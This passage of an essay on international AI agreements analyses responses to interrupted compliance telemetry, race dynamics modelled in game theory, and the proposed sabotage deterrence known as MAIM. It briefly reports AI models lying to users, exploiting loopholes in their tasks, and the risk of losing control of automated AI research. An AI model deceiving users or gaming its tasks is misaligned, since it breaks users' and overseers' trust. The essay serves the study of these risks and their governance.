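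If the host is breaking out, the staged rule gives it 66 more hours before any penalty than the automatic rule, which would start sanctions at hour six. Its chips could have performed just under 10^24 operations by hour six and about 10^25 by hour 72, which is ten times the draft's limit but only 2 per cent of 5 × 10^26. The earlier start is not a great advantage, because sanctions take months to have an effect and do not switch off any chips. Even if the host had secretly completed 99 per cent of the work and needed only 35 more hours, penalties at hour six would not stop it, because only fail-closed chips or an attack could.

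The main advantage of the automatic rule is deterrence. A government that knows it will lose its foreign chip supplies after six hours, and cannot hope to avoid this by negotiating, may never start cheating. Under the staged rule, a cheating government knows how long it can work undisturbed. A patient one might use a series of 70-hour gaps, so the verifier would have to add the gaps together, as in the earlier proposal for presumptions.

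With the invented wartime figures used earlier, the probability of breakout after such a cut is about 8 per cent, so the automatic rule would punish 12 compliant states for every one that was breaking out. Suppose that 80 per cent of compliant states would meet the staged rule's demands within 72 hours, since they could at least switch off their chips, but only 5 per cent of states breaking out would. The probability of breakout would then be about 0.5 per cent for a host that met the demands and about 28 per cent for one that did not.

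A 28 per cent chance of breakout would narrowly justify the embargo in the earlier example, where the formula gave a threshold of 25 per cent. But governments following the staged rule would still punish about five compliant states for every two that were breaking out. The measures at hour 72 should therefore be ones that governments can reverse within days, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Lifting everyone's training limits could not be reversed this way, because the models trained in the meantime would still exist after the host was found compliant.

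## How a misread interruption could speed up an AI race

In the naval example, lifting everyone's training limits over a broken cable could start a race that neither country wanted. Nobody has seen this happen under an AI agreement, since none is in force, but governments have taken similar steps over nuclear weapons.

### From a broken cable to a race

Suppose that country A is keeping to the agreement when a torpedo cuts its cable, and that country B is its main rival.

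| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B stops receiving A's telemetry | A backup link, or a visit by a neutral technician |
| 2 | B's analysts assume that A is breaking out | Records of how often A's links fail for ordinary reasons |
| 3 | B trains above the limit or cuts its safety tests | A rule that limits stay in force during an investigation |
| 4 | B closes its own sites to inspectors | A duty to keep admitting them during any dispute |
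| 5 | A concludes that B is breaking out and starts to race | A direct line on which both can offer to stop together |

Analysts who lack information often assume the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the US had 40. The US still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up.

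Domestic politics can push estimates the same way. Daley writes that opponents of a nuclear test ban stressed that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but they made the most generous assumptions about how well it would work. After a telemetry cut, opponents of the AI agreement in B could similarly assume that A had perfect algorithms and a large stock of hidden chips.

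B might then cut its safety tests before it openly broke any limit. Inspectors who count chips and check the size of training runs would probably not notice. Once B exceeded the limits, it might close its sites to hide the larger runs, to deny A a list of targets, or to answer in kind, as the United States did when it withheld its own data after Russia suspended New START.

A knows that its own cable broke by accident, so it may see B's reaction as unprovoked or suspect that B had been waiting for a pretext. By this stage B has in fact stopped complying, so an inspection of its data centres would confirm A's fears. The sequence is much easier to stop in the first two steps, while both countries are still complying and can prove it.

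If each of the last four steps in the sequence had an even chance of following the one before, one innocent interruption in 16 would end in a race. With 20 members, each having a 1 per cent yearly rate of innocent interruptions, there would be one race every 80 years on average. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, there would be one about every 12 years. Halving the chance of any single step would halve the risk.

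### Why haste matters

Governments in a race have less time to check for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scher and colleagues explain that this is hard to check because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. The hardest problems may appear only when a model is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

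Developers have struggled with easier problems even without an international emergency. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, although developers had tried hard to prevent it. Users could also trick the models fairly easily into giving answers developers had tried to block.

A race would make the models more capable while leaving less time to fix such faults. If B believes A began a 145-day training run three weeks ago, an obvious way for B to catch up is to drop three weeks of tests.

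A government that feels it is losing the race might also hand AI research over to AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year. The authors think that attempting this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably end in a loss of control.

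They fear that officials would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Before the first nuclear test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the real risk was lower. Germany had also already surrendered, so they were no longer racing the Nazis.

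### When dropping the limits would pay

B might keep its limits even if it deeply distrusts A. Suppose B values a disaster or a victory by A at 0, lasting restraint by both countries at 0.9, and winning the race safely at 1. A country racing alone has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the figure used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium. If both race, the chance of disaster doubles to 30 per cent and each is equally likely to win.

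If B drops its limits and A notices and joins in, B can expect 0.35, which is half of 70 per cent. If B keeps its limits, it gets 0.9 when A is compliant and nothing when A is breaking out. Dropping the limits is therefore better for B only if the probability that A is breaking out exceeds 61 per cent. In the earlier example, that probability was 62 per cent after the peacetime interruption, which would barely justify dropping the limits, and only 8 per cent after the wartime one.

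These invented figures make racing look more attractive than it is, because they leave out every milder response. But they also assume that A would notice if B raced. If B could race in secret while a compliant A kept its limits, B would expect 0.85 in that case, and the threshold would fall from 61 per cent to 12.5 per cent. B is therefore much more likely to overreact if it can first close its own sites to inspectors. An agreement that keeps inspectors in B's data centres during A's interruption helps protect A, whether B is tempted to race because it suspects A of cheating or because it wants to get ahead.

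### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Economists and political scientists have built several models of dangerous technology races, which reach different conclusions about whether less information makes a race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

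A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster nothing. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
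|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong.

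A country would still know its own progress after a telemetry cut, so the cut resembles a move from the last column to the one before it. That move lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged in every row except the third, where enmity is mild and cutting corners gives a large advantage. In that row, the risk rises from 42 per cent to 56 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues change one assumption of the earlier model, that the highest score always wins. In their version luck also matters, to a degree set by a number they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, each country has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As it rises, a small lead becomes more likely to settle the race. In one of their examples, where capabilities run from zero to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy if decisiveness is above 6, and less dangerous if it is below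 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a country whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time.

Openness helps countries that are far apart in a race, because the one behind has little reason to gamble. It harms countries that discover they are close. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The missile gap illustrates the danger of secrecy when a country wrongly believes it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

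They also consider races in which the loser's project can cause a disaster, as an AI training run might. Each country then has less to gain from its own caution, because the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway. If both projects matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's project matters, unless it would have chosen complete safety.

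A country that thinks it is losing may react in different ways. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that model, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development.

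### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

All these models begin with a race already under way. After a telemetry cut under an agreement, B faces a different uncertainty, because it no longer knows whether A is racing at all.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to this problem. It quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined it. In the paper's model, two rivals develop a technology that may destroy them both. The rivals are firms, but the paper notes that the model may also apply to countries. Either rival can stop for good and keep the benefits of what it has already built. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each wants to stop, but only if the other does.

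If each country sees immediately when the other stops racing, both stop by a definite point. If the news arrives after a random delay, a country that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet. When the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because neither country expects its rival to notice in time if it stops. It is still possible for both to stop despite a long delay.

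Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each country fears its rival may never stop racing. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither country would gain by changing its own alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the countries could either stop together or race to disaster. With high trust, there is an upper limit on the chance that two countries that are willing to stop will race for ever. That limit falls to a quarter when the odds that a rival is willing to stop are twice the minimum for high trust.

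Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help. In one of their examples, each country thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If the average delay in news is more than about 2.3 periods, the two may stop together. If it is less than about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each country would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A telemetry cut that turned a very short delay into a moderate one could therefore do a lot of harm, especially if it also reduced trust.

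The model differs from an AI agreement mainly in that countries cannot start again after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the definite stopping point would no longer hold if countries could restart. Threats to resume might prolong a race or persuade both sides to stop earlier.

Political scientists studying war reach a clearer result about secrecy. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) considers a country that might invest in weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the country from investing, and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the country may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once they are ready. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the country is arming.

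In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake writes that the delay between investing and becoming stronger matters because it gives the rival time to attack. In an AI agreement, that delay is the breakout time.

Even if deterrence worked, compliant countries would still be in danger, because a larger share of interruptions would have innocent causes as breakouts became rarer. If fear of attack cut the share of countries attempting a breakout from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and governments still attacked after every peacetime interruption, about seven in ten of the countries they attacked would be compliant.

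The models' results differ partly because they deal with different facts. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities, while Debs and Monteiro study what happens when a country can't see whether its rival is arming at all. Monitoring could in principle show that A is within the limits without showing how good its AI models are. Daley calls for something similar, "filterability," which means that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country can check what they collected. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this to be possible against a hostile state. If it is possible, losing the evidence of compliance would be harmful whatever the effect of rivals knowing each other's capabilities.

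### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to discourage breakouts without waiting for a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI or lose control of its AI, and that large data centres are easy to damage. States should therefore expect others to sabotage any project that seems too dangerous. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

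Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that begins with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, missile strikes on them, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know this ladder in advance so that they do not misread an attack. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

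In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics who doubt that anyone could know when to act. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that states can't easily observe each other's AI progress and that sudden advances could surprise them. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, argued that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

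Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They name large-scale, fully autonomous AI research as a clear reason for sabotage, but say that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals, for instance, have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining what counts as one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal.

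A telemetry cut is a difficult case for this scheme. It does not show whether AI systems are doing autonomous research, so B should respond to a cut alone by asking for an inspection and perhaps by spying. But B would know that A might be hiding that research, and the scheme sets no deadline for finding out. This ambiguity might make A more cautious before a breakout, but it could also make B act too soon after an accident.

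Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival protects its data centres against attack and keeps rejecting transparency and negotiation despite earlier escalation, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. That would be stronger evidence than one sensor that has stopped reporting. But the earlier escalation might include sabotage, and a compliant country would also protect its data centres after sabotage. It might also stop sharing information about their cooling and power supplies, since that could help a saboteur.

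Sabotage would also make every outage harder to explain. If A's chips start failing and its monitoring equipment stops reporting, A may suspect B of a covert attack, while B may suspect A of a breakout. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because they can pass for ordinary training errors. A country that knows this has reason to suspect sabotage whenever its equipment breaks. The threat of sabotage might well deter deliberate cheating, but it could also lead each side to mistake the same accident for a deliberate first move by the other.

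### The danger of doing nothing

Members might respond to these risks by ignoring interruptions, particularly in wartime, which would let a government hide a breakout by waiting for a crisis. On the earlier wartime figures, each interruption has about an 8 per cent chance of concealing a breakout, so members who ignored nine of them would more likely than not have missed at least one breakout. That probability would be higher if governments timed their breakouts to coincide with crises.

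Inaction might not prevent a race either. B's intelligence service would notice the silence whether or not the agreement required a response, and its generals and AI developers would draw their own conclusions. Without an official investigation, they would have no findings to weigh against the worst-case estimate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, countries that distrust each other enough race even though both would have been willing to stop. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that some might attack instead.

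Ignoring interruptions would also weaken the agreement for countries that want to comply. If nothing happens when A keeps a data centre closed to inspectors, B's military will ask why B should keep admitting them. A also loses if it is complying, because nobody comes to confirm its innocent explanation.

If the suspicion is correct, A may gain days or weeks of work on a forbidden model while B investigates and keeps its own limits in force. B could reduce that advantage by preparing its response early. For example, while a technician is still travelling to A's data centres, B could draw up the orders to halt chip deliveries. It can do this without starting its own training run or sending A's inspectors home.
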